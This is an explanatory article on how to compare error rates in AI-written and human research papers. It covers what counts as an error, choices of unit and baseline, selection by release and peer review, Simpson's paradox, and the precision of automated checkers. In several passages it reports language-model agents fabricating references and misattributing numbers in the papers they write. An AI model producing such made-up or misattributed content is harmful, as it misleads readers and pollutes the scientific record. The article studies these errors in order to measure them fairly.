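# Comparing the error rates of AI-written and human research: the evidence and how to compare fairly

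## What is compared, and what an error rate counts

The error rate of a body of research is the number of errors in it, or the number of papers with at least one error, divided by the total number of papers, claims, references or another stated unit. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have written complete papers since 2024, and in 2026 they proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Scientists and editors want to know whether this work is wrong more or less often than the work of human researchers. To answer this, they need two rates that count the same thing in the same way, and such pairs are rare.

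On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models. It withdrew three of them, or 0.4%, the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. At the end of the month, Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that a language model had flagged major errors in about 6% of 656 mathematics papers on arXiv, the server where authors post papers before peer review. Compared directly, these figures seem to show that human mathematicians are about fourteen times as error-prone as OpenAI's model.

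The 0.4% and 6% can't be compared directly because they count different things. The 0.4% counts withdrawals of OpenAI's manuscripts after one day, when hardly anyone could have read all 722, so it leaves out every error that nobody had noticed by then. The 6% counts the hits from an active search, in which Gehrunger and his colleagues at MathArena had a model extract each paper's main theorems and look for explicit counterexamples. The same search on OpenAI's manuscripts might return far more than 0.4%, or less. The search also misses faulty proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexample.

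### How each kind of work comes about

An AI-written paper is one whose research and text were produced by a language model or agent, with people setting at most the topic and the budget. An agent is a language model that has tools, such as a program that runs code, and works in a loop until the task is done. An AI-assisted paper has human authors who used a language model for part of the work. Proofs and Prompts reports that over a quarter of arXiv papers in August and September 2026 acknowledged using AI, so readers can no longer assume that a paper with human authors was written without it.

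In experimental fields, an agent usually works through a fixed series of stages. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which first generates ideas and filters them using the web and Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers. It then runs experiments, starting from either a code template that reproduces a known training run or its own script. It plots the results and writes a paper in the style of a machine-learning conference, justifying each potential citation in writing, and an automated reviewer assesses the manuscript. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a later system in which a critic agent at every stage either accepts a draft or sends it to another agent for refinement. That system also simulates a round of peer review, in which it runs further experiments and revises the manuscript.

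People often still take some part in AI-written research. In the four attempts described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), one agent turned a hypothesis into a step-by-step plan, the coding agent Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments, and another agent outlined the paper for Claude Code to fill in section by section. But people ended most of the failed experiments, so these papers are near the border between AI-written and AI-assisted work.

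Errors can enter at each handover between stages. The model that writes the text takes its numbers from files produced by an earlier stage, and it can take a real number from the wrong file. Misattribution means reporting a real value as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. Of 53 unsupported numbers that human labellers examined for *Beyond fabrication* (2026), 47 were misattributions.

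A mathematical proof is simpler to produce because it involves no experiment. The model receives an open problem and returns an argument, which a reader who knows the field can check from the text alone. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The released manuscripts are a selection from the model's work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts concern 372 of them. A failed attempt that is never released is not an error, any more than a mathematician's abandoned draft is, but an error rate for the released manuscripts does not describe everything the model wrote. Because announced successes alone don't show how many attempts were made, Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath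 Erdős*, gave every model they tested the same 68 open problems and the same budget of $300 per problem.

A human paper goes through more readers, over a longer time. Its authors check their own draft and, in many fields, post it as a preprint, a version that no referee has read. CERN Courier (2026) calls arXiv the main channel for such papers in physics, mathematics and computer science. A journal or conference then sends the manuscript to referees, who may catch errors and ask for changes before publication. Afterwards, readers can still raise problems, for example on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. The authors may then issue a correction, or the journal may retract the paper. The same paper can therefore have five errors as a preprint, three when published and two after a correction.

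AI-written manuscripts tend to enter this sequence at the preprint stage, often unchecked by their authors. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a field to work in and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers expected a full review to take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They pointed out that publishing assumes an author has checked the work before a referee does, and that they had not checked most of this output.

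### Lean

Mathematics has a kind of check that other fields lack. Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs and a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in that language. A person or a model formalises the theorem and its proof, that is, translates them into Lean, and a small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before. An author can leave the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing argument, and then, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, Lean also accepts everything that rests on the unproved lemma. Searching the files for the word easily catches this. It is harder to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. If it doesn't, Lean has certified a different theorem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, therefore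 makes its confidence in Lean-checked solutions conditional on the problem being formalised correctly. For an error count, a complete Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem rules out wrong steps in the argument, but it does not check the references or what the introduction says about earlier work. By the count of Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results in OpenAI's release had complete Lean proofs by 10 October.

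### What is an error and what is not

An error is a statement, number, proof step or reference in a paper that competent authors, shown the problem, would agree is wrong and needs to change. This test excludes disputes of taste. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a similar definition in *To Err Is Human*, for which they built a checker on the language model GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published machine-learning papers. They counted wrong formulas, invalid derivations, miscalculations and contradictions between text and results, and told the checker to ignore novelty, writing quality and choices of experimental design. An AI-written paper has no author whose agreement would mean much, so specialists in the field have to judge the suspected error, or someone has to check it against the agent's code and logs, which often settles the question faster than relying on an author's memory would.

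This definition excludes several other failings of research, and a comparison is unfair if it counts them for only one of the two groups, AI-written or human research.

A study can fail to replicate, meaning that a second team repeated it and got a different result, even if the original paper has no errors. If researchers test a drug that does nothing, at the customary 5% threshold for statistical significance, one such test in twenty will show an effect by chance even when every number in the paper is right. Replication studies measure whether findings are true of the world, so their failure rates can't be read as error counts, which cover only the mistakes a paper makes about its own data and arguments.

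A weak design is also not an error if the paper describes it accurately. A trial with twelve patients and no control group supports very little, and a referee may reject it for that reason, but nothing in the text needs correcting. The audit standard in *FARS* (2026), which presents an automated research system and 166 papers it wrote, separates ordinary methodological weakness from cases where the manuscript contradicts its own records.

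It is harder to decide when an overstated conclusion counts as an error. An enthusiastic adjective in an abstract is a matter of tone, but a reader can check a claim about how widely a result holds against the paper's own evidence. One of the errors planted in real papers to test automated referees in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is a claim in an astrophysics paper that a result holds "regardless of the mass ratio or turbulence source", which goes further than the paper's evidence. The sensible rule is to count an overstatement only when the paper's own results contradict it or plainly fail to cover it. Checkers will still disagree about borderline cases, so a comparison should report these separately.

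Fraud combines error with intent to deceive, so when a researcher invents data, an investigation has to establish what that person knew. The question of intent is much harder to pose for a language model, but an error count does not need to answer it. A number that no experiment produced is false whoever wrote it. Fabrication, meaning the reporting of a number, experiment or reference that never existed, should therefore count as an error in both AI-written and human papers, without any judgment of blame.

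Failing to credit earlier work is a separate problem, because it doesn't make a theorem false. Scientific American reported that the key step in a group-theory result by OpenAI's model Astra combined ideas from two papers from 2016 and 2019, and that specialists found the result less novel than it first appeared.

### Types of error

Most errors belong to one of five types. A calculation error is a wrong result from the right inputs, such as a lost sign or a percentage of the wrong total. A proof-step error is a line in an argument that does not follow from the lines before. In one machine-learning paper that Bianchi and colleagues examined, the authors wanted to show that two graphs with the same final summary must be the same graph. They assumed that the summarising function never gives the same output for two different collections of values, and concluded that the two graphs have the same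 end nodes. The assumption guarantees that the pooled values match, but not that they came from the same nodes.

In a mismatch between text and code, the paper describes one procedure but the researchers or the agent ran another. One of the errors planted in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* is a methods section that describes a single analysis stacked over twelve baselines, when the results come from a separate analysis of each. Checkers find this type of error far more easily when they have the code. The audit standard in *FARS* gives reviewers each paper's code, logs and raw output, but human authors seldom release that much. An audit that has this material only for the AI papers is likely to find more mismatches in them, even if the true rates are the same.

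Reference errors range from a misspelt author's name to a cited paper that does not exist. An inference error is a conclusion that the results do not support, even though each number is correct. Examples are a causal claim based only on a correlation and the astrophysical overstatement above.

Bianchi and colleagues instead grouped errors by where they appear, with 54.0% in mathematics and formulas, 31.4% in the text, 9.3% in tables and figures and 5.3% in cross-references. A typo in an equation and a broken proof both belong to the largest group. To compare these shares with an audit that sorts errors by cause, a reader would have to reclassify the errors.

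### Severity

You can't tell much about an error's consequences from its type. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The same mistake would be harmless in a paper where it appeared in only one line and the authors had used the right sign in their notes and everywhere else.

A major error makes a central claim of the paper false or unsupported until someone reworks it. All other errors are minor, though some studies divide errors further. The MathArena search that Proofs and Prompts describes sorted 656 papers into four grades. The model found no counterexample in 36% of the papers, only an "edge" case in 28% (the intended meaning is clear but the literal statement has a gap), a minor error with a simple repair in 30%, and a central claim that needed reworking in 6%.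 The error rate is therefore 6% if only major errors count, and 64% if minor errors and edge cases count too.

Other studies set the threshold for a serious error differently. Bianchi and colleagues called a mistake "substantive" if it could change some of a paper's results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader. This is broader than the definition of a major error. One of their substantive mistakes was a dataset size given as 30 million pairs when the real figure was about 0.3 million, which misleads readers whether or not any result depends on it. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, which introduces a test set of 91 errors in 83 published papers, uses a stricter threshold and includes only errors serious enough to have prompted a published correction or a retraction. But an error meets this threshold only if someone notices it and an editor or author acts on it, so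 a grave mistake in a paper that few people read may never qualify.

Graders also disagree. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, human reviewers confirmed 263 mistakes and graded 86 of them as substantive. The automated checker graded 76 as substantive, including 62 of the reviewers' 86. The totals are close, but the checker left out more than a quarter of the mistakes that the reviewers considered substantive. A comparison of major errors needs one written definition of a major error and graders who apply it without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the paper.

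Besides the three withdrawals, OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs by 10 October. Leech and colleagues called such repairs normal for mathematics at the frontier. If each repair was to a different manuscript, counting them raises the share of manuscripts with an acknowledged error from 0.4% to 2.4%. The right figure depends on whether the repaired errors had left a central claim unsupported.

### The unit

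A hypothetical 20-page machine-learning paper has 80 checkable claims, 40 references and five errors. A formula lacks a minus sign that reappears on the next line, two digits in a table are swapped, a sentence points to the wrong figure, and one reference has the wrong year. The fifth error is major because the abstract reports the accuracy of the best run as the average over five runs, and the true average does not beat the older method that the paper is supposed to improve on.

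| Unit | Any error | Major errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers with an error | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Errors per paper | 5 | 1 |
| Errors per page | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Share of claims that are wrong | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 80 (1.25%) |
| Share of references that are wrong | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

All of these are correct error rates for the same paper. If the authors put the true average in the abstract and remove the claim of an improvement, every figure in the right-hand column falls to zero, but the share of papers with any error stays at 100%.

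The choice of unit can also decide which side has the lower error rate. Suppose an agent writes up the same study in 8 pages, with 30 claims, two of them wrong, and no errors in the references. The agent's version does better per paper, with two errors against five in the human version. The two versions tie at 0.25 errors per page. The agent's version does worse per claim, with 6.7% of its claims wrong against 5%.

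The share of papers with at least one error depends heavily on paper length. If each claim in a paper is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, a paper with *n* claims has at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 1%, that is 18% for a paper with 20 claims and 55% for a paper with 80. Two equally careful authors would therefore look very different on this measure if one wrote much longer papers. When papers are long and the checker is sensitive, the measure can hardly distinguish one group of papers from another. Bianchi and colleagues' checker, for example, flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of their 2,500 papers. Differences can still show in the average number of flagged mistakes per paper, which was 4.66, and in the share of papers with a potentially substantive mistake, which ranged from 24% to 36% across the two conferences and one journal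 in the sample.

Real errors are not independent, however. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 fabricated references in 50 survey papers about AI. If these had been distributed at random, we would expect 11 or 12 papers to contain at least one. Only four did, and two of those held 11 of the 13. The rate per paper is 8%, and the average is 0.26 fabrications per paper, even though 46 papers had none. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found a similar pattern, with 38 untraceable citations in 13 of 353 conference papers. When errors cluster like this, a study should report both the share of papers with errors, which gives the chance of picking up a bad paper, and the number of errors, which measures how much false material is in circulation.

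Claims are the fairest unit when papers differ in length, but they are also the hardest to count. A table with 60 cells can count as one claim or 60, and a proof can count as one claim or a hundred. An auditor who splits the text more finely adds many correct claims to the denominator, which lowers the error rate. The auditor therefore has to set one splitting rule for both AI-written and human papers before anyone looks for errors.

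### Rate and total

A body of research can have a lower error rate than another and still contain more wrong papers. If 2% of 40,000 papers have a major error, 800 papers are wrong. If 4% of 15,000 do, 600 are wrong. Someone who picks one paper at random is half as likely to get a wrong one from the larger group, but that group has 200 more wrong papers for others to find, cite by mistake or correct. It also has 39,200 papers without a major error, compared with 14,400 in the smaller group. Whether the extra sound papers are worth the extra wrong ones depends on how much the sound papers add, and error rates don't measure that.

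The growth of arXiv gives this comparison practical importance. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported the server's own figures of 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. Boboris attributed part of the increase to AI tools that speed up some stages of research, though the figures do not separate AI-written papers from AI-assisted ones or from papers written without AI. arXiv tightened its limit on submissions per person from 1 October, but submissions that month still rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

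At that pace, the share of papers with a major error would have had to fall by about half between September 2024 and September 2026 to keep the monthly number of such papers level. The number of people who handle the papers has not automatically doubled. Boboris counted almost 9,000 support tickets that the September submissions generated for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators, and the moderators do not referee papers.

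## Choosing the human baseline and matching the work

Any collection of human papers can serve as the baseline, and the choice can change the result. Gehrunger's 6% comes from mathematics preprints, while Bianchi and colleagues studied machine-learning papers that referees had accepted. The right baseline depends on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. A lab head deciding whether to give a project to an agent or a student needs different human papers from an editor deciding whether to send AI-written manuscripts to referees.

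### Preprints, journals and leading venues

AI-written manuscripts usually reach readers as preprints, before any referee has corrected them, so human preprints are the closest match. Peer-reviewed papers are a better baseline for a reader who now relies on journals and wants to know whether AI-written preprints are as safe to use. That comparison is unequal because referees have corrected only the human papers, and researchers who make it should say so.

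Authors on arXiv can also replace a paper after readers point out mistakes, which can lower its error count, so a study should compare first versions with first versions. A survey of 12,750 arXiv papers by unslop (2026), which makes a detector of AI-written text, used first versions for a different reason, to keep revisions made in 2026 from adding newer text to papers from 2023.

Papers from leading venues are meant to be a demanding baseline. If AI-written papers have fewer errors than these, they probably have fewer than the typical paper too. If they have more, the typical paper could still have even more errors. This reasoning depends on papers from leading venues having fewer errors than typical papers, which isn't obvious because ambitious papers may be harder to get right. The typical paper is the better baseline for judging how AI-written papers change the literature as a whole.

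King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, deliberately chose a strong human baseline, though they compared referee reports, not papers. The human reports came from well-paid experts, and editors and authors had judged them unusually good. The AI reports were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. They also cite two earlier comparisons with conflicting results. Human referees of 119 articles in BMJ Open raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, but two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reports on 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. The journals, judges and models all differed, so it's hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of human referees.

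### Experts or students

AI should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work, such as experts for proving a conjecture that has been open for decades, or students for tasks that a lab would normally give them. In *AI在科学出版中并非更慢更差更贵* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Zhao Bin of Fudan University asserts that AI already writes better papers than most newcomers to research. He gives no measurements and mainly praises the prose, which can be fluent even when the numbers are wrong. Student work is hard to collect for a baseline because a supervisor has usually corrected it before anyone else reads it. Theses and first drafts come closer to what students produce alone.

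### How much of the human baseline is AI-assisted

The human baseline can be people working without AI, which shows how a model compares with humans, or people working with AI, which shows how it compares with current practice. Papers from before 2023 are almost entirely work done without AI, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Current papers include both kinds, and researchers have tried to measure the proportions using authors' acknowledgements, vocabulary and commercial detectors.

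Counting acknowledgements gives the lowest estimates of AI use. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) found that the share of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. In biology, *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* (Abrishami) put the share of preprints acknowledging a language model at 17%. These figures miss authors who used AI but didn't disclose it. In the blog post *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, telescoper (2026), an editor at the Open Journal of Astrophysics, writes that in his experience authors who do declare AI use understate it.

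Vocabulary gives much higher figures. Language models favour certain words, such as "delve" and "underscore", and Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used 379 of these marker words to study 1.2 million biomedical papers. For each word they fitted a trend to the years 2018 to 2022 and extended it to estimate how many papers would contain the word if nobody used AI. If *q* is the share of papers that do contain it, *h* the expected share and *m* the share among AI-assisted papers, then the AI-assisted share of all papers is

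(*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*).

Nobody can observe *m*, but it can't be more than 1, and setting it to 1 gives a minimum for the AI-assisted share. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, were AI-assisted. To get an estimate instead of a minimum, Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers with at least one word from a large set. Almost every AI-assisted paper contains one of them, so *m* is close to 1. They estimated that 52% of papers in 2024 were AI-assisted, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025.

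Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, found that this method can overestimate AI use in full texts because papers have grown longer. When they ran it on astronomy papers with words unrelated to AI use, such as "galaxy" and "redshift", the resulting estimate was that 51% of papers were AI-assisted. The median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. The 89% for biomedicine may be too high for the same reason. But Holzwarth and colleagues also used random excerpts with a fixed length of 255 words, and the estimates for December 2025 were still 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

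Saad and Ting's own method counts marker words relative to a paper's length. They calibrated it on papers from before 2020, which were written without chatbots, and on 392 papers whose authors declared that they had used a model. They estimated that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 showed signs of AI in their wording, or up to 80% under other assumptions about how human vocabulary would have changed. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers included a declaration of AI use. For the first half of 2026, the estimate is 87%.

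Signs of AI in a paper's wording don't mean that a model did the research. Almost all the declarations Saad and Ting read mention grammar, clarity or editing, and their method counts even an author who had a chatbot tidy a single section. For errors in proofs, Abrishami's 6% is probably closer to the relevant share than any estimate from vocabulary, although it too depends on what authors admit.

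Removing every paper that an AI detector flags is an unreliable way to build a purely human baseline. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors on 642 abstracts. Neither flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015, and they flagged 15% and 9% of those from 2023 to 2025. When a model only reworded an existing abstract, they flagged between 38% and 80% of the results, depending on the detector and the period, but they flagged fewer than 4% of the AI versions after a program designed to disguise AI text had rewritten them. Filtering would therefore remove many papers whose authors had only used AI to polish their English, and keep those whose authors had disguised a machine's draft. It would also remove more papers in some fields than in others, since one detector flagged 2% of recent chemistry abstracts and 27%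 of those in theology.

### Papers from before 2023 or current ones

Older papers are the least likely to have involved AI, but they cover different topics and used different software, and readers have had years to find their mistakes. If the checker is a language model, its training data may also include some of the published corrections.

Current papers avoid these problems, but some of their errors may come from AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that references to nonexistent sources are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched no known source rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half did rose by only 0.1 points. So a researcher can't remove AI errors from the baseline by excluding a few very bad papers.

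How much the period matters depends on the type of error. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no fall in errors in mathematical theorems since 2022, which suggests that the two baselines were still close for mathematics. But the paper appeared in June 2026, before most of the rise in acknowledged AI use between April and August.

The best solution is to use both baselines. Suppose that 4% of papers from before 2023 have a major error, 6% of current human papers do and 5% of AI-written papers do. The AI-written papers are then worse than unaided human work but better than current practice. The error rate of AI-assisted papers is harder to determine because it depends on how common they are. If unaided authors still have a rate of 4% and 54% of current papers are AI-assisted, the assisted papers must have a rate of 7.7%. If 80% are AI-assisted, their rate is 6.5%. The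 AI might not be the cause of the higher rate, because authors who use it may differ from those who don't.

### Selection by release and by peer review

The public sees only part of the research that AI systems and people produce. The AI work released may include only attempts that passed the system's own checks. For example, OpenAI's manuscripts cover 372 of the about 4,000 problems it tried. People also abandon drafts, and journals reject many of the manuscripts they receive.

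Suppose an AI system and a group of human researchers each write 1,000 drafts, and call a draft wrong if it has a major error. The AI writes 400 wrong drafts. After checking its drafts, it releases 500 of the 600 sound ones and 100 of the 400 wrong ones. The human researchers write 200 wrong drafts. After checking theirs, they release 720 of the 800 sound ones and 80 of the 200 wrong ones. Both groups send everything they release to a journal that accepts half of the sound papers and a quarter of the wrong ones.

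| Share with a major error | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Per released paper | 100 of 600 (16.7%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Per accepted paper | 25 of 275 (9.1%) | 20 of 380 (5.3%) |

The AI does worse at every stage. But someone who compared its accepted papers with human preprints would find error rates of 9.1% and 10%, respectively, and conclude that the AI was slightly better. Comparing the AI's raw drafts with published human papers would make it look almost eight times as error-prone, although its error rate is never more than twice the human rate at the same stage.

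The error rate per attempt matters to someone who plans to run the system and check the drafts. The rate per released paper matters to readers of preprints, and the rate per accepted paper matters to readers of journals.

Peer review lowers the error rate only if it rejects wrong papers more often than sound ones. A journal that rejects 90% of its submissions at random, or for being dull, doesn't change the error rate. Referees may also rely on signs of quality that no longer work. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) describes a study by Mathijs De Vaan and colleagues, which found that before language models, the arXiv papers with the most complex prose were the most likely to reach a journal. Among AI-assisted papers, complex prose no longer predicted acceptance. If editors used good writing as a rough guide to careful work, even the same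 journal selected papers differently in 2021 and 2026.

### Matching the work

Papers at the same stage can still differ in ways that affect their measured error rates, so a study should match them as closely as it can. It should match field first, because readers can check a proof from the text but often can't check an experiment without the data. It should also match the type of contribution, because a survey with 200 references has more chances to cite something wrongly than a paper that proves a short theorem. The closest match is a pair of papers on the same question, one written by a human and one by an AI.

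Difficulty is harder to match because people tend to judge it after seeing the answer, and a problem looks easier once a model has solved it in three hours. Specialists should therefore rate each problem's difficulty before anyone attempts it, or use existing records, such as how long the problem has been open and how many people have published on it.

A fair comparison also needs a rule for how much time and money each side gets. Adamczewski and Bloom could give every model $300 per problem, but there is no obvious equivalent for a person. Suppose a human paper costs $20,000 in working time and an agent's draft costs $50. If each side gets one attempt, the agent spends 1/400 as much. If each side gets $20,000, the agent can write many drafts, check them repeatedly and pay an expert to read the best one. The first rule tests what the AI can do cheaply, and the second tests what it can do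 with the resources that people have. Under either rule, the AI's costs should include the hours people spend choosing problems, stopping bad runs or correcting drafts.

### When the totals mislead

If a study doesn't match the work for difficulty, its overall error rates can make the less accurate group look more accurate. For example, if people mostly work on hard problems and an AI system mostly works on easy ones, the AI system could have a lower overall error rate even if it makes errors more often than people on both kinds of problem.

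| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 90 wrong of 900 (10%) | 12 wrong of 100 (12%) |
| Easy problems | 2 wrong of 100 (2%) | 27 wrong of 900 (3%) |
| All problems | 92 wrong of 1,000 (9.2%) | 39 wrong of 1,000 (3.9%) |

The AI's overall error rate is less than half the human one, yet its error rate is higher than the human one on both hard and easy problems. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises here because nine-tenths of the AI's work is on easy problems, where both the AI and humans make few errors.

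Standardisation corrects for this by calculating what each side's overall error rate would be if both did the same mix of work. It multiplies each side's error rate in each class of work by that class's share of the common mix, then adds the results. If half the problems are hard and half are easy, the human rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%, and the AI rate is 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 3% = 7.5%.

| Common mix | Human | AI |
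|---|---|---|
| 90% hard, as people do now | 9.2% | 11.1% |
| 50% hard | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| 10% hard, as the AI does now | 2.8% | 3.9% |

The AI has a higher error rate under all three mixes, but the size of the gap varies. A study should choose the mix that fits its question. The human mix is the right one for estimating what would happen if AI took over the work people do now. In other data, the AI might be better on easy problems and worse on hard ones, and the choice of mix would then determine which has the lower overall error rate. A study of such data should report the rate for each class rather than rely on a single total.

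Standardisation needs an AI error rate for every class of problem, so the study has to leave out any class that no AI system has attempted. Small samples also make the comparison uncertain. The AI's 12% error rate on hard problems is based on only 12 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its two-point disadvantage runs from about 5 points in its favour to 9 points against it. The hard-problem rate gets nine-tenths of the weight under the human mix. In a real study, these counts would show that the AI's apparent advantage came from the mix of problems, but they wouldn't establish that the AI was worse.

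### Which standard AI should meet

Even with perfectly matched rates, people disagree about how low the AI's rate ought to be. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, started one such argument in July 2026 with his editorial "AI in scientific publishing: Slower, worse, and more expensive". In the passage that Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) quotes, he argued that rigorous human checking of AI-generated papers was creating bottlenecks, and that publishers needed more human effort to keep the scientific record sound.

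Thorp isn't against using AI. In an earlier post, *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, he wrote that software helps Science catch altered images and make sure authors post their data, and that this has improved its papers. But the journal has to pay for the software, and people have to read its reports and deal with each problem it finds. He had seen the same pattern with electronic health records and online courses, which let institutions do more but didn't save them money.

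One argument for holding AI-written papers to a higher standard than human ones is that the people who produce them leave the work of checking to others. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, explains that a manuscript used to take months to write, so its author usually knew its weak points better than anyone and could answer for them. When a draft takes an afternoon, whoever submits it may not have that knowledge. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed accounts of how authors used AI, so that referees would at least know how a paper was produced.

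Zhao's article in 虎嗅网 is a ten-point reply to Thorp's editorial. He objects that the editorial applies a double standard, since human authors also make mistakes and journals had already retracted thousands of medical papers in which AI played no part. He blames the pressure to publish, which rewards quantity whatever tools people use. He also notes that Thorp gave no figures for how many more papers Science now rejects, or how many fraudulent ones got through. This is his best point, because a claim that publishing has got worse needs measurements from before and after. But Zhao also gives no figures for his own claim that AI saves far more work across science than it adds in checking.

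Zhao's complaint about double standards leads to a parity standard, under which AI-written papers are acceptable if they are wrong no more often than current human papers. Bresnahan (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs and the work of science* that a language model's involvement reveals very little about whether research is good. He would ask of any paper what its authors tested, whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether others can reproduce the work. This seems right for a reader judging a single paper, since a false theorem does the same damage whoever wrote it.

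Parity in error rates doesn't answer Thorp's complaint, which is about the total work of checking. A lower error rate wouldn't reduce that work much unless referees trusted it enough to read less carefully. His argument is therefore a better case for making producers check their papers before submission, or pay for the checking, than for requiring any particular error rate. It is weaker where checking takes little work, as with a theorem that has a complete Lean proof and a formal statement that specialists have confirmed.

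A third standard compares AI with the best results people and AI achieve together. Zhao proposes that AI do the first screening and check references, while people judge novelty and ethics. If people alone have a major error in 6% of their papers, AI alone in 5% and the two together in 3%, the AI passes the parity test, but a funder who can afford the combination should still prefer it. The comparison has to include the cost of the extra human hours, which Thorp expects to cancel out the savings.

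Schaffner and Torgler observe in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* that people and machines increasingly produce papers, code and figures together, while assessment still treats this work as evidence of one person's competence. Researchers therefore already combine their work with AI, but mostly by having a model edit their prose. A test of the third standard needs human teams that use AI to look for errors in their results, and the vocabulary of published papers doesn't show which teams do this.

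## Judging whether a flagged error is real

A flag is a checker's report that something in a paper is wrong. It counts as a detected error only when someone confirms it. Flags often can't be confirmed because the checker misread the paper or objected to a legitimate choice, so the number of flags can be several times the number of real errors.

### Why most flags can be false

A checker's sensitivity is the share of flawed papers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound papers that it leaves unflagged. Its precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Precision depends on the papers as well as the checker, because it falls when errors are rare.

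Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers have a major error, and a checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 16 of the 20 wrong papers and 49 (5%) of the 980 sound ones. Only 16 of the 65 flagged papers have a major error, so the precision is 25%. Most of the flags are wrong, even though the checker flags only 5% of sound papers, because there are 49 times as many sound papers as wrong ones.

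If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *r* the share of papers that have a major error, then

precision = *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)).

The same checker gives very different results as errors become more common:

| Papers with a major error | Flagged papers per 1,000 | Of these, really wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | 8 | 14% |
| 2% | 65 | 16 | 25% |
| 5% | 88 | 40 | 46% |
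| 10% | 125 | 80 | 64% |
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The number of wrong papers doubles between the first two rows, but the number of flagged papers barely changes. When few papers are wrong, the number of flags mostly reflects the checker's mistakes. Raising specificity to 99% increases precision in the 2% case from 25% to 62%.

Specificity of 95% per paper is also harder to reach than it sounds, because a checker examines many claims in each paper, and longer papers give it more chances to flag a sound claim. If it wrongly flags one sound claim in a thousand, independently of the others, it will flag 3.0% of sound papers with 30 claims and 7.7% of those with 80.

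It isn't always clear which measure a published figure refers to. The Black Spatula Project uses language models to look for mistakes in papers, and the blog post *ai checks papers for errors* quotes a report that the project's system is wrong about an error around 10% of the time. If that means that 10% of its flags are false, its precision is 90%. If it means that the system flags 10% of sound papers, its precision would be 14% when 2% of papers are wrong and its sensitivity is 80%. The wording fits the first meaning better. Analysing a paper cost the project between 15 cents and a few dollars, but experts had to check each alleged error, and the project's founder, Steve Newman, called finding those experts the greatest bottleneck.

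### 872 alleged errors in astrophysics

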